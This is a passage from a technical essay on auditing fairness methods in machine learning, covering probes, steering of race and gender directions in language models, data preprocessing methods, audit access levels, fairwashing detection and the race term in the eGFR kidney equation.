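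But they did find it, without retraining the penalised network. Jiang and colleagues' third premise, that finding the attribute's influence in such a model requires retraining, is therefore too strong. How much an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the auditor needs besides the fair network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the last layer reveal people's group? | People's data and group membership | Probe accuracy |
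| How many decisions depend on apparent group? | The same, true labels, and enough data to train a two-headed network | An estimated share of decisions |
| What would the unconstrained network have decided? | All of this, plus some of the unconstrained network's decisions, to fit two numbers | Approximate decisions |

An auditor with the access that Jiang and colleagues assume could run the probe by training it on half of the test data and checking it on the other half. The swap test is possible only if the test set is large enough to train an image network, or if the auditor can find similar data elsewhere. The last question comes closest to their definition of influence, and there the auditor needs part of the very thing that the definition withholds. (The $f$ head, which the auditor trains without a penalty, could serve as a rough substitute.)

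A developer can also turn the transparent two-headed model into an opaque one without changing its decisions. Both heads are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers $z(x)$. If $w_f$ and $w_g$ are their weights, the developer can merge them into a single head with weights $w_f + a_1 w_g$. The merged network has the same structure as a network trained with a penalty. An auditor who receives the two heads can set $a_1$ and $a_2$ to zero and list everyone whose decision changes. With only the merged weights, the auditor has to start with a probe, even though gender has the same influence in both cases.

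### Race and gender directions in language models

Since 2025, researchers have taken encodings that language models learned in training and turned them into visible steps in the forward pass. One such step is the correction that Karvonen and Marks use for résumé screening, which moves every candidate to the midpoint between the averages for Black and white people. At each layer, the difference between those averages gives, after scaling, a direction $u$ of length 1. If $b$ is the midpoint's position along that direction, the edit changes the internal numbers $v$ to

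$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the current position along the direction. If the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6, a candidate at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does everyone else. Nothing changes at right angles to $u$. The same edit removes the gender direction.

In realistic hiring prompts, four open-weight models had favoured Black candidates by up to 11 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. The edit reduced the gaps to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. It also shrank the gap on anonymised résumés that hinted at race only through an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. Because the race direction came from a separate set of invented scenarios, this suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, and not only to other information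 in college names, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, but Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. The edit evidently removed more than race and gender from that model.

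This has an advantage over FMP for an auditor, because the model's weights never adapted to the edit and switching it off restores exactly the model the developer started with. But the edit acts on every word at every layer, so the auditor can learn little about the final decision by inspecting it in one place and has to run the whole model twice, once with the edit and once without.

However, the model already used race or gender before the edit. Alignment training, which shapes a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text, leaves its own encoding of these attributes in the weights. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) examined 29 language models, which favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment training had shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher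 hiring odds, and that of disability towards lower odds. Switching off a later edit does not undo these shifts.

A visible edit also may not remove the information it targets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that push a model's internal numbers from one gender towards the other. In Llama-2-7B, new probes recovered the original gender 78.1% of the time before any edit and 89.1% to 99.3% of the time after three existing kinds of edit, even though the model now usually favoured words for the other gender. The paper's own method lowered the figure to 63.3%, but it also degraded information about people's professions. An edit that depends on someone's original gender can itself reveal that gender. Karvonen and Marks's edit moves everyone to the same point, so these figures may not apply to it, but they are a reason to run a probe after any edit.

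Auditors can also use a direction to test a model without correcting it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) moved each case to a neutral point, then pushed it towards one group or the other by varying amounts and measured how the output changed. When Llama 3.1 rated credit applicants, changing the stated gender moved the predicted risk by less than 1 percentage point, while steering along the gender direction produced a 5-point difference.

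Their most striking results come from an invented criminal trial in which the only evidence is something the defendant said. The table gives the difference in conviction rates in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black defendants. Two of the tests change the text, and the other two steer the model along a race direction that the researchers extracted from different sets of writing.

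| Model | Change dialect | State race | Steer, dialect data | Steer, identity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The effect of steering had the same sign every time, while the text tests gave effects of widely different sizes and, for Saul, a model built for legal work, different signs. But Saul's steering result fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the steering direction came from different data and a different layer. An auditor could reasonably report that Saul's convictions depend on its representation of race, but shouldn't put much trust in the exact figure.

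Steering can also show what a model could do with the attribute rather than what it does. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. The average difference between the model's internal representations of the two sets grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 units by the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, the difference was only around 1% of the size of the representation.

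When Tripathy and Buckmann added 40 times this difference to the middle layers, the model refused nearly all the applicants with white names it had previously approved. Pushing refused applicants with Black names the other way changed few decisions. Qwen2.5 was instead most sensitive for approved applicants with Black names. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so unfamiliar names alone don't explain the result. But a 40-fold push is far larger than anything an ordinary application would cause, so the near-equal approval rates are better evidence of how the model treats applicants in normal use.

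Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to break the difference down into recognisable parts with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into many simpler features. The features that varied most between the paired applications had no evident connection to race. The researchers could shift the model's internal numbers along its race direction and count the decisions that changed, but they couldn't identify the direction's components.

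## Sensitive attributes used to revise the training data

Jiang and colleagues call it "infeasible" to understand how a model became fair when developers used a sensitive attribute to revise the data before training. That is too strong for methods that follow fixed rules, because anyone with the original data can list what changed, but it is closer to the truth for methods that learn how to transform the data. In both cases, an ordinary model is then trained on the changed data and used to make decisions about people, and a list of the changes doesn't show how they affected those decisions.

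### Changing labels near the decision boundary

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants. It approved 40 of the 60 people in Group A and 10 of the 40 in Group B. The approval rates are 67% and 25%, a gap of about 42 percentage points.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, close such gaps by swapping labels, which they call "massaging". They first train an ordinary classifier to score everyone. They then relabel the highest-scoring refused people in the disadvantaged group as approved, and the same number of the lowest-scoring approved people in the other group as refused. The number of swaps in each group is

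$$M = \frac{\text{gap} \times n_A \times n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

Here that is 0.417 × 60 × 40 / 100, or 10. After the swaps, both groups have a 50% approval rate, and the total number of approvals is still 50. Choosing people near the decision boundary keeps the loss of accuracy small.

In Kamiran and Calders's example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and the employer hires four of the men and two of the women. Changing one label in each group makes the hiring rates equal. A rejected woman with a score of 40% becomes "hired", and a hired man with a score of 69% becomes "rejected". An auditor with both versions of the data can identify these two people and argue about whether their new labels are right.

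### Reweighting by hand

Kamiran and Calders also offer a gentler method that leaves every label alone and changes how much each person counts in training. The weight for someone in group $s$ with label $y$ is

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. For the 100 loan applicants:

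| Group and label | People | Calculation | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |
| A, refused | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, approved | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| B, refused | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of one half. Four numbers describe the whole revision, and anyone with the original counts can check them by hand.

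A weight of 2 means the training program counts an error on that person twice. Reweighting is therefore hard to separate from changing the training objective, and Kamiran and Calders call it a form of cost-sensitive learning. When a program can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until each group's count matches its weighted count.

### Balanced data, unbalanced decisions

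Removing the gap from the data doesn't necessarily remove it from the model's decisions. Suppose the lender's model sees only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and predicts the share of approvals among past applicants with the same income:

| Income | Group A | Group B | Prediction, original data | Prediction, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 people, 35 approved | 10 people, 6 approved | 75% | 68% |
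| Low | 15 people, 5 approved | 30 people, 4 approved | 20% | 27% |

With a cutoff of 50%, both models approve everyone with a high income and nobody else, which is 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Reweighting therefore leaves the 50-point gap unchanged. Massaging changes 20 labels, and the predictions become 73% and 22%, but no decision changes either. With a cutoff of 70%, however, the reweighted model would approve nobody. None of these effects is visible in the four weights or the list of swapped labels.

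Real models use more features, and the demographic parity gap usually shrinks. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census data, where the task was to predict high income and sex was the sensitive attribute. One of their methods duplicates and drops records of people near the decision boundary. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

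The remaining gap depended on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new person by the majority among the $k$ most similar past cases. When Kamiran and Calders trained such classifiers on massaged data, a larger $k$ gave higher accuracy but also a larger gap. This makes sense because a swapped label decides the outcome when $k$ is 1, but 18 other neighbours can outvote it when $k$ is 19. Lohaus and colleagues found that deep networks trained on relabelled photographs treated people differently by apparent gender.

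### Shifting features until the groups match

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep the labels and change the features. Their method, the disparate impact remover, replaces each value $x$ with

$$\bar{x} = Q_{med}\big(F_s(x)\big)$$

where $F_s$ gives the person's rank within group $s$, and $Q_{med}$ gives the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint. This is much like Chzhen and colleagues' mapping, applied to a model's inputs instead of its finished score.

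Their invented example uses SAT scores, which average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. The repaired scores average 475 for both, with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. A developer can also repair the data partially. At half strength, the woman gets 687.5 and the man 562.5.

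In the open-source fairness library AIF360, the *DisparateImpactRemover* tool has only two settings, the sensitive attribute and a repair level from 0 to 1. With these and the original data, an auditor could recompute every value in the changed data. The changed data are also a better guide to what the tool does than a description of the method. For example, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes the remover as modifying labels, but comparing the two datasets would show that the labels are unchanged.

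Repairing the data also allows a test that doesn't involve the final model at all. Suppose a lender approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Anyone who guesses "A" for each approved person and "B" for each refused one will be wrong about 60% of A and 20% of B, an average error of 40%. So unequal decisions always give away some information about group membership. Feldman and colleagues use this to prove that a model can break the 80% rule only if someone could guess the group from its inputs with an average error of at most

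$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model approves. If $\beta$ is 25%, the threshold is about 47%. An auditor who finds that even the best possible classifier does worse than this knows that no model trained on those features, however opaque, will break the rule at that approval rate. The difficulty is knowing that a better classifier doesn't exist.

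Data repaired by the remover can still fail the test, because the remover repairs features one at a time. Suppose high earners tend to have large debts in group A and small debts in group B. Repairing income and debt separately gives both groups the same distribution of each, but a model can still predict the group from the two features together.

The loss of predictive accuracy also varies between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured how well a classifier could still predict the original labels, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Full repair lowered the score from about 74% to 72% on the Adult income data, but from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data.

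Gambs and Ngueveu (2022), in *Fair mapping*, object that merging the groups' distributions can produce unrealistic profiles. For example, the revised data might list a master's degree or a PhD for someone who only finished high school. An auditor can see that change clearly, but it may be hard to defend.

Some fixed recipes for revising data can make predictions less fair. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested a "correlation remover", which adjusts features so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive attribute, on income data from Alabama. XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, made much less fair predictions with the revised data than with the raw data, possibly because small adjustments can reveal the sensitive attribute. If a remover adds 0.4 to women's years of education and subtracts 0.3 from men's, then 12 years becomes 12.4 for women and 11.7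 for men, and the model can infer everyone's sex from the decimals.

### Revising new applicants' data as well

A model trained on repaired test scores must also be given repaired scores for new applicants. The man's score of 500 must first be converted to 625, which requires knowing his sex. So although researchers classify the disparate impact remover as pre-processing, using it this way means the sensitive attribute is used to compute each prediction, in a separate step before the model runs.

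An auditor can then give the finished model each applicant's original and repaired features and list the decisions that differ. This comparison has the same weakness as switching off the correction in fair message passing, because the model's weights come from training on repaired data. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) avoids that weakness by building a preprocessor that changes the disadvantaged group's inputs to an existing model and leaves its weights alone. This method meets Jiang and colleagues' definition of transparency, as group cutoffs can, if the existing model was built without using the sensitive attribute and the auditor can bypass the preprocessor.

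### Learned representations

Other methods train a program to convert each record into a new set of numbers that reveals little about the sensitive attribute but keeps other useful information. In an early version, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their similarity to a set of prototypes, which are typical points that the method learns from the data. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2019) give the probability of assigning a person $x$ to prototype $v_k$ as

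$$P(Z=k \mid x) \propto e^{-d(x,v_k)}$$

where $d$ is a distance. Someone at distance 1 from one prototype and 2 from another has probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the approval rates for the two prototypes are 80% and 30%, the person's predicted chance of approval is about 67%. A reader can follow that arithmetic and look at the prototypes, but not say why training put them where it did.

Representations learned by deep networks are even harder to inspect. A network might turn an applicant's income, debt and employment history into 64 numbers, none of which corresponds to any one of the originals. An auditor can't compare old and new values, as they could with the list of swapped labels. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) designed the representations in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* to be given to third parties whose aims are unknown. A company that receives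 only the representation can't look up what the original records contained.

An auditor can test how much information about the sensitive attribute remains. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, adversarial training reduced a simple probe's AUC for predicting the attribute to 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although a more powerful classifier might recover more. Some methods also guarantee a limit on unfairness. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier technique, Fair Normalizing Flows, that puts an upper bound on the unfairness of any classifier trained on the representation. An auditor could rely on this bound without understanding what the numbers in the representation mean.

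Claims that a representation removes the attribute without harming performance deserve suspicion. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that when new data resemble the training data, a fair representation that removes the sensitive information ordinary training would have used must harm performance.

Gambs and Ngueveu's own method is a compromise. It learns to change the records of disadvantaged groups so that they resemble those of the most advantaged group, whose records should stay unchanged. Because the features keep their original meaning, an auditor can see that someone's income went from 30,000 to 34,000, but not why it became 34,000 rather than 36,000, since a neural network computes the change.

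### Masking and rewiring graphs

When the training data describe linked people, a developer can mask some of their features or rewire the graph by adding and deleting links. *EDITS* (2021) does both before training to reduce measured bias in the features and links, and any graph network can then train on the result. An auditor could compare the original and revised graphs to see which links had been deleted.

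*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to select edges. An edge is "bias-prone" if it joins two people from the same group and either touches a well-connected person or forms part of a triangle. Each time the network averages over neighbours, it randomly drops each bias-prone edge with a probability of 10 to 30% and multiplies the ones it keeps by 0.7 to 0.9. With a 20% drop probability and a multiplier of 0.8, a bias-prone edge keeps 64% of its strength on average. The list of bias-prone edges stays the same throughout training, but reproducing a training run would also require the random draws.

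The rule probably selects most same-group edges. An edge qualifies if either end is well connected, and Lu and colleagues tried definitions under which roughly 40 to 60% of people count as well connected.

Training also includes a penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions. Lu and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time and measured the demographic parity gap, in percentage points:

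| Version | NBA | German | Credit | Income | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.29 | 3.12 | 1.48 | 3.38 | 1.11 |
| No fairness penalty | 6.54 | 4.47 | 8.91 | 21.84 | 0.57 |
| No edge filtering | 9.20 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 2.88 | 1.42 |
| Same number of edges, chosen at random | 7.43 | 2.12 | 1.18 | 3.25 | 1.06 |

Lu and colleagues credit the targeted filtering for the smaller fairness gap, but their results suggest that the penalty was mostly responsible. On Income, removing the penalty raised the gap from 3.38 to 21.84, while removing the filtering lowered it slightly. Filtering random edges gave a smaller gap than filtering the selected ones on every dataset except NBA, the smallest of the five. An auditor with the full list of filtered edges would know exactly how the developer had changed the graph, but could easily conclude that those changes had made the model fair.

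### What a record of the changes can show

The value of a record depends on what the method changed:

| Method | What the developer should record | What the auditor can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Old and new labels, and the scores used to choose them | Whose outcomes changed, and why those people |
| Reweighting | The weights | How much each kind of case counted |
| Disparate impact remover | Old and new features, and the repair level | Every changed value, and the rule behind it |
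| Learned representation | The original data and the trained converter | How much group information remains |
| Edge filtering | The rule, the selected edges and the random draws | Which links the training weakened |

An auditor with the original data, the revised data and the revision method can check that the method produces the revised data from the original, count the changes in each group, and measure any gap that remains in the data. To see how the changes affected decisions, they also need the developer's training program and its settings. They can then train the same model several times on each version of the data and compare the decisions. This is ordinary work for a developer, and it is "infeasible" only if the auditor cannot access the training data, as Jiang and colleagues assume.

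Losing one of the three items matters more for some methods than others. With reweighting, the auditor has little need for a separate copy of the original data, because the labels are intact and the weights can be ignored. After massaging, a swapped label looks like any other, so without the original data nobody can tell which of the 50 approvals really happened. If only the recipe is missing, the auditor can still see whose labels changed, but not whether the developer chose them by score or by hand.

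An auditor who receives only the finished model has none of this information. The reweighted lending model predicts 68% for people with high incomes, and the auditor has no way to see from that number that training on the original data would have given 75%. The auditor can still measure the gap between groups or train a probe. But if the gap is small, they can't tell whether the developer revised the data or the data had little bias to begin with.

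## What an auditor can check, and what visible use has led to

What an auditor can find out depends on what the company hands over, as well as on where the sensitive attribute entered the calculation. Some auditors can only submit applications and read the answers. Others hold the model, or the model plus real cases labelled by group. A few get everything, including the training data and code. The table shows what the main test at each level reveals about three kinds of fairness method:

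| Auditor holds | Test | Correction step at prediction | Penalty or adversary in training | Revised training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Swap the stated attribute | Decisions change if the step reads the attribute | Usually nothing changes | Usually nothing changes |
| The model | Switch off the step | Decisions change on invented cases | No step to switch off | No step to switch off |
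| The model and group-labelled cases | Switch off the step, or train a probe | A list of real people whose decisions depend on the step | Whether the model's internal numbers reveal group | Whether the model's internal numbers reveal group |
| Everything | Retrain without the attribute | Full influence, including on the weights | Full influence | Full influence |

An auditor needs little more than an application form to submit the same application twice, changing only the stated group. If the model uses a different cutoff for each group, some applicants will be refused once and approved once. The hair-length model would give the same answer both times, because it relies on a proxy instead. Answers that never change therefore show that a model ignores the stated attribute, but not that it ignores proxies.

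An auditor can measure influence, as Jiang and colleagues define it, by retraining the model. This works for any method but takes several training runs. If a developer built the model without the attribute and then added group cutoffs, the auditor only needs to switch the cutoffs off.

More queries help an auditor measure the gap between groups more than greater access to the model's inner workings does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained other networks to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the estimating network, and how much of the classifier's inner workings that network could use. With reasonably large estimating networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the inner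 workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

An auditor can use sampling error to estimate how many decisions are needed. If a lender approves about half of each group, 50 decisions from each give a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points on the gap between their approval rates. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 decisions from each group. For small groups, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends working out the smallest gap the data could reveal, instead of comparing a single number with a fixed limit.

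The same thesis describes CONDOR, a test for rankings whose scoring formula is secret. The auditor needs people's features, their groups and the final ranking. CONDOR removes from both the ranking and group membership whatever the job-relevant features explain, then measures the association between what remains. The auditor still has to decide which features count as relevant, and the parties often disagree about that.

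Some models handle certain cases with a short list of rules and send the rest to a black box, so an auditor may be able to follow the decisions for some people but not others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, found that such models can send some demographic groups to the black box far more often than others. Simple constraints during training reduced the difference with little loss of accuracy.

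### Guessing the group from a model's explanations

A swap misses proxies, and a probe shows that a model holds information about group without showing that the model uses it. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proposed a test that looks at how each feature contributes to predictions. They call it the equal treatment inspector. It works as follows:

1. Split each person's prediction into contributions from individual features. Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features. The contributions sum to the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction.
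2. Leave out the contribution of the sensitive attribute itself, if the model uses it.
3. Train a simple classifier, the inspector, to guess people's group from the remaining contributions.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on people who were not in its training data. A value reliably above 0.5 means that the model treats the groups differently.

Mougan and colleagues proved that equal treatment in their sense guarantees demographic parity, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a lender's model considers income and length of employment. For everyone in group A, income adds 0.10 to the score and employment subtracts 0.10, while for everyone in group B the signs are reversed. All the totals are equal, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But the inspector can guess everyone's group correctly from the two contributions, so their treatment isn't equal in this sense.

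An auditor can't just check the contribution of the sensitive attribute, because a model's predictions can differ between groups even when that contribution is zero. Suppose a feature $x$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the sensitive attribute is $x^2$, so everyone is in group 1 or group 4. If a model predicts $x$, the attribute's contribution is zero under both common ways of calculating Shapley values. Yet the predictions are always −1 or 1 for group 1 and −2 or 2 for group 4.

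In one synthetic test, an input revealed group membership but had no bearing on the outcome, so using it would not have improved the model's predictions. The inspector's AUC correctly stayed near 0.5, while classifiers trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive. On US census data, with race as the sensitive attribute, the inspector detected differences that the predictions alone did not show. It also identified education as a strong proxy for race and hours worked as a weaker one.

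The inspector's test is very strict, however. If one group earns more on average and the model rewards income, the contributions from income will differ between the groups, and the model can fail whether or not income is fair to consider. A method can also fail even if it is easy to inspect and closes the gap it targets. For example, a lender might openly add points for group B until both groups have the same approval rate, but the inspector doesn't include those points and still detects the difference in income.

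### When the operator runs something else

All of these tests depend on the audited model being the one that makes the decisions. A lender could show an auditor a simple rule with two cutoffs and use a different model for real applicants.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes how a platform could deceive an auditor. Under European rules such as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, auditors often work through a dedicated interface that the platform controls. The platform can answer the auditor's queries with a compliant model while serving the public a discriminatory one. An auditor who relies on that interface alone can't detect this form of fairwashing.

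Their remedy is a second, independent source of decisions, which doesn't have to match the first exactly. For example, an auditor might collect decision letters from real applicants. The letters may leave out some details, so a few would disagree with the interface even if the lender were honest. An auditor who can estimate how often that should happen can tell when there are too many disagreements.

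*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can also use biased sampling to mislead an auditor who accepts its labelled dataset as proof of fairness. The paper proposes that auditors use what they already know about the task.

Access to a model's inner workings helps more with catching deception than with measuring a gap. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. A detector that received only the final prediction did no better than chance (AUC 0.50), however many queries it had. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11, to roughly 0.69. These gains are a good reason to give auditors the numbers from inside a correction step, but an AUC of 0.69 is still far from reliable, and the models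 were tiny, with only five inputs.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a model owner who watches the audit and starts to falsify answers depending on the auditor's current estimate of the gap. Their auditor learns from comparisons between people in different groups, and can still estimate the gap if the owner corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half. They also point out that auditing conflicts with confidentiality, because an auditor who can send enough well-chosen queries may be able to copy the model. This gives the owner a legitimate reason to limit queries.

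Cryptographers have a different solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A lender would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. Each decision would then come with a proof that the committed model produced it. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to give individual customers a certificate of how fairly a neural network treats people like them. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint.

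Proofs like these work just as well for a penalty hidden in the weights as for a visible correction, so an auditor could trust a fairness figure for a model they had never seen. But a proof covers only the statement its designers wrote down. It doesn't show that the training data were accurate, and a lender could still use another model for applicants who don't ask for a proof.

### Similar fairness scores, different people

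Honest companies still have to choose a method, and methods with similar scores can help and harm different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets. They applied several fairness methods, tuned where possible to reach similar accuracy and fairness, and listed the people whose predictions each method changed. On every dataset, less than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. On the Credit dataset, the figure for demographic parity was below 2%.

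The low overlap on Credit is weak evidence that the methods picked different people. One method changed 0.42% of predictions and another changed 18.41%, so the overlap could be at most about 2.3%. On Adult, the methods changed between 8.6% and 18.9% of predictions, which would have allowed an overlap of up to about 45%, so the low overlap there shows that the methods did pick different people.

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. In the table, the first number is the average percentage of predictions a method changed, and the second is the percentage it changed in all ten runs.

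| Method | Adult | Compas | Credit | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 8.57 / 8.49 | 15.98 / 13.52 | 1.03 / 0.64 | 18.20 / 17.32 |
| Reject option | 11.17 / 11.17 | 13.64 / 13.64 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 47.66 / 47.66 |
| Learned representation | 11.66 / 2.40 | 24.51 / 3.25 | 6.74 / 4.21 | 25.75 / 4.57 |
| Adversarial training | 11.55 / 4.15 | 16.54 / 1.51 | 7.43 / 3.10 | 20.71 / 12.96 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.89 / 0.06 | 31.12 / 29.70 | 18.41 / 0.03 | 27.35 / 0.01 |

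Group thresholds and the reject option, which relabels uncertain predictions according to group, both use the sensitive attribute openly at prediction time. Each affected nearly the same people in every run. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and combines them. On the Adult dataset, it changed almost 19% of predictions in a typical run, but almost nobody was affected in every one of the ten runs. Chance therefore largely decided who was affected, probably because the method picks at random among its models when it makes a prediction.

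This is some of the best evidence for visible corrections, since a developer can give an affected person a reason that will still hold after another run. But the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the underlying network apparently stayed the same across the ten runs, and retraining it would change who scores close to a cutoff.

Visible corrections don't always affect fewer people, though. In Krco and colleagues' table, the reject option changed almost half of all predictions on the Dutch dataset, far more than any other method, even though they write that it and the other post-processing method changed the fewest predictions on all datasets.

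Methods with similar fairness scores also differed in how they closed the gap. On Adult, the learned representation gave about 17% of people a positive prediction, while the reject option gave only about 9% one. More than 37% of the changes that exponentiated gradient made there did nothing to narrow the gap, because they helped men or hurt women. An auditor can find these differences, which the fairness scores alone don't show, by querying the original model and the fair one on the same group-labelled cases, without access to the inside of either.

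### Fairness fixes on a vendor's scores

Organisations that buy a model often receive only its scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies what a college can do in this position. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students will fail to finish their programmes, so that advisors can contact them. McConvey and colleagues couldn't test a vendor's own system, so they trained a replica on half of 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They then applied six fairness methods without using the replica's internals, and measured the results on a quarter of the records (42,138) set aside for testing.

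A positive prediction here is a prediction that the student will succeed. The table shows the results of using each method to try to close the gap between domestic and international students.

| Method | Predictions changed | Domestic, predicted to succeed | International, predicted to succeed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 |
| GetFair (one tuned threshold) | 942 | 79.4% | 91.6% | 12.2 |
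| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 71.3% | 92.1% | 20.8 |
| Modification with bias scores | 76 | 75.6% | 91.2% | 15.6 |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20.0 |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 15,485 | 47.0% | 43.6% | 3.4 |

The reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap. McConvey and colleagues had programmed both to favour the smallest group, assuming it was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them than of other students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who went on to struggle, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, so advisors would have missed many more of them.

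When the researchers set the reject option to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap fell to 8.6 points. But the share of struggling domestic students whom advisors would miss rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Bias mitigation with the same setting changed nothing. Group-balanced thresholds came closest to parity by flagging about half of all students as at risk, far more than the college's advisors could contact.

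Modification with bias scores almost eliminated the equal opportunity gap between women and men, because it predicted success for nearly everyone who did succeed. But it also predicted success for 83.7% of the women who struggled, up from 56.1%, and for 73.4% of the men who did, up from 40.6%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard improve while the students who need help become harder to find.

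They argue that colleges that buy a sealed model can't detect misdirected corrections, but this seems too pessimistic. Because the correction is a separate step, the college has the predictions from before and after it, along with everyone's group. It could easily find the mistake by counting the 706 changes and seeing that all of them went to international students. But it still can't learn why the vendor's model scored the two groups so differently.

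These exact figures come from one college and a replica, and the rule about group size comes from the researchers' own versions of the two methods. Other software might define disadvantage differently.

### A printed race term and a hidden bias

A medical formula used race in a way everyone could see. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the eGFR by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

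The multiplier's effect on a patient was simple to calculate. It raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9. In the US, an adult generally needs an estimate of 20 or below, or to be on dialysis, to start accumulating time on the waiting list for a kidney transplant, so the multiplier alone could delay that start for a Black patient. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor substitute for the biological differences the equation was meant to capture. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

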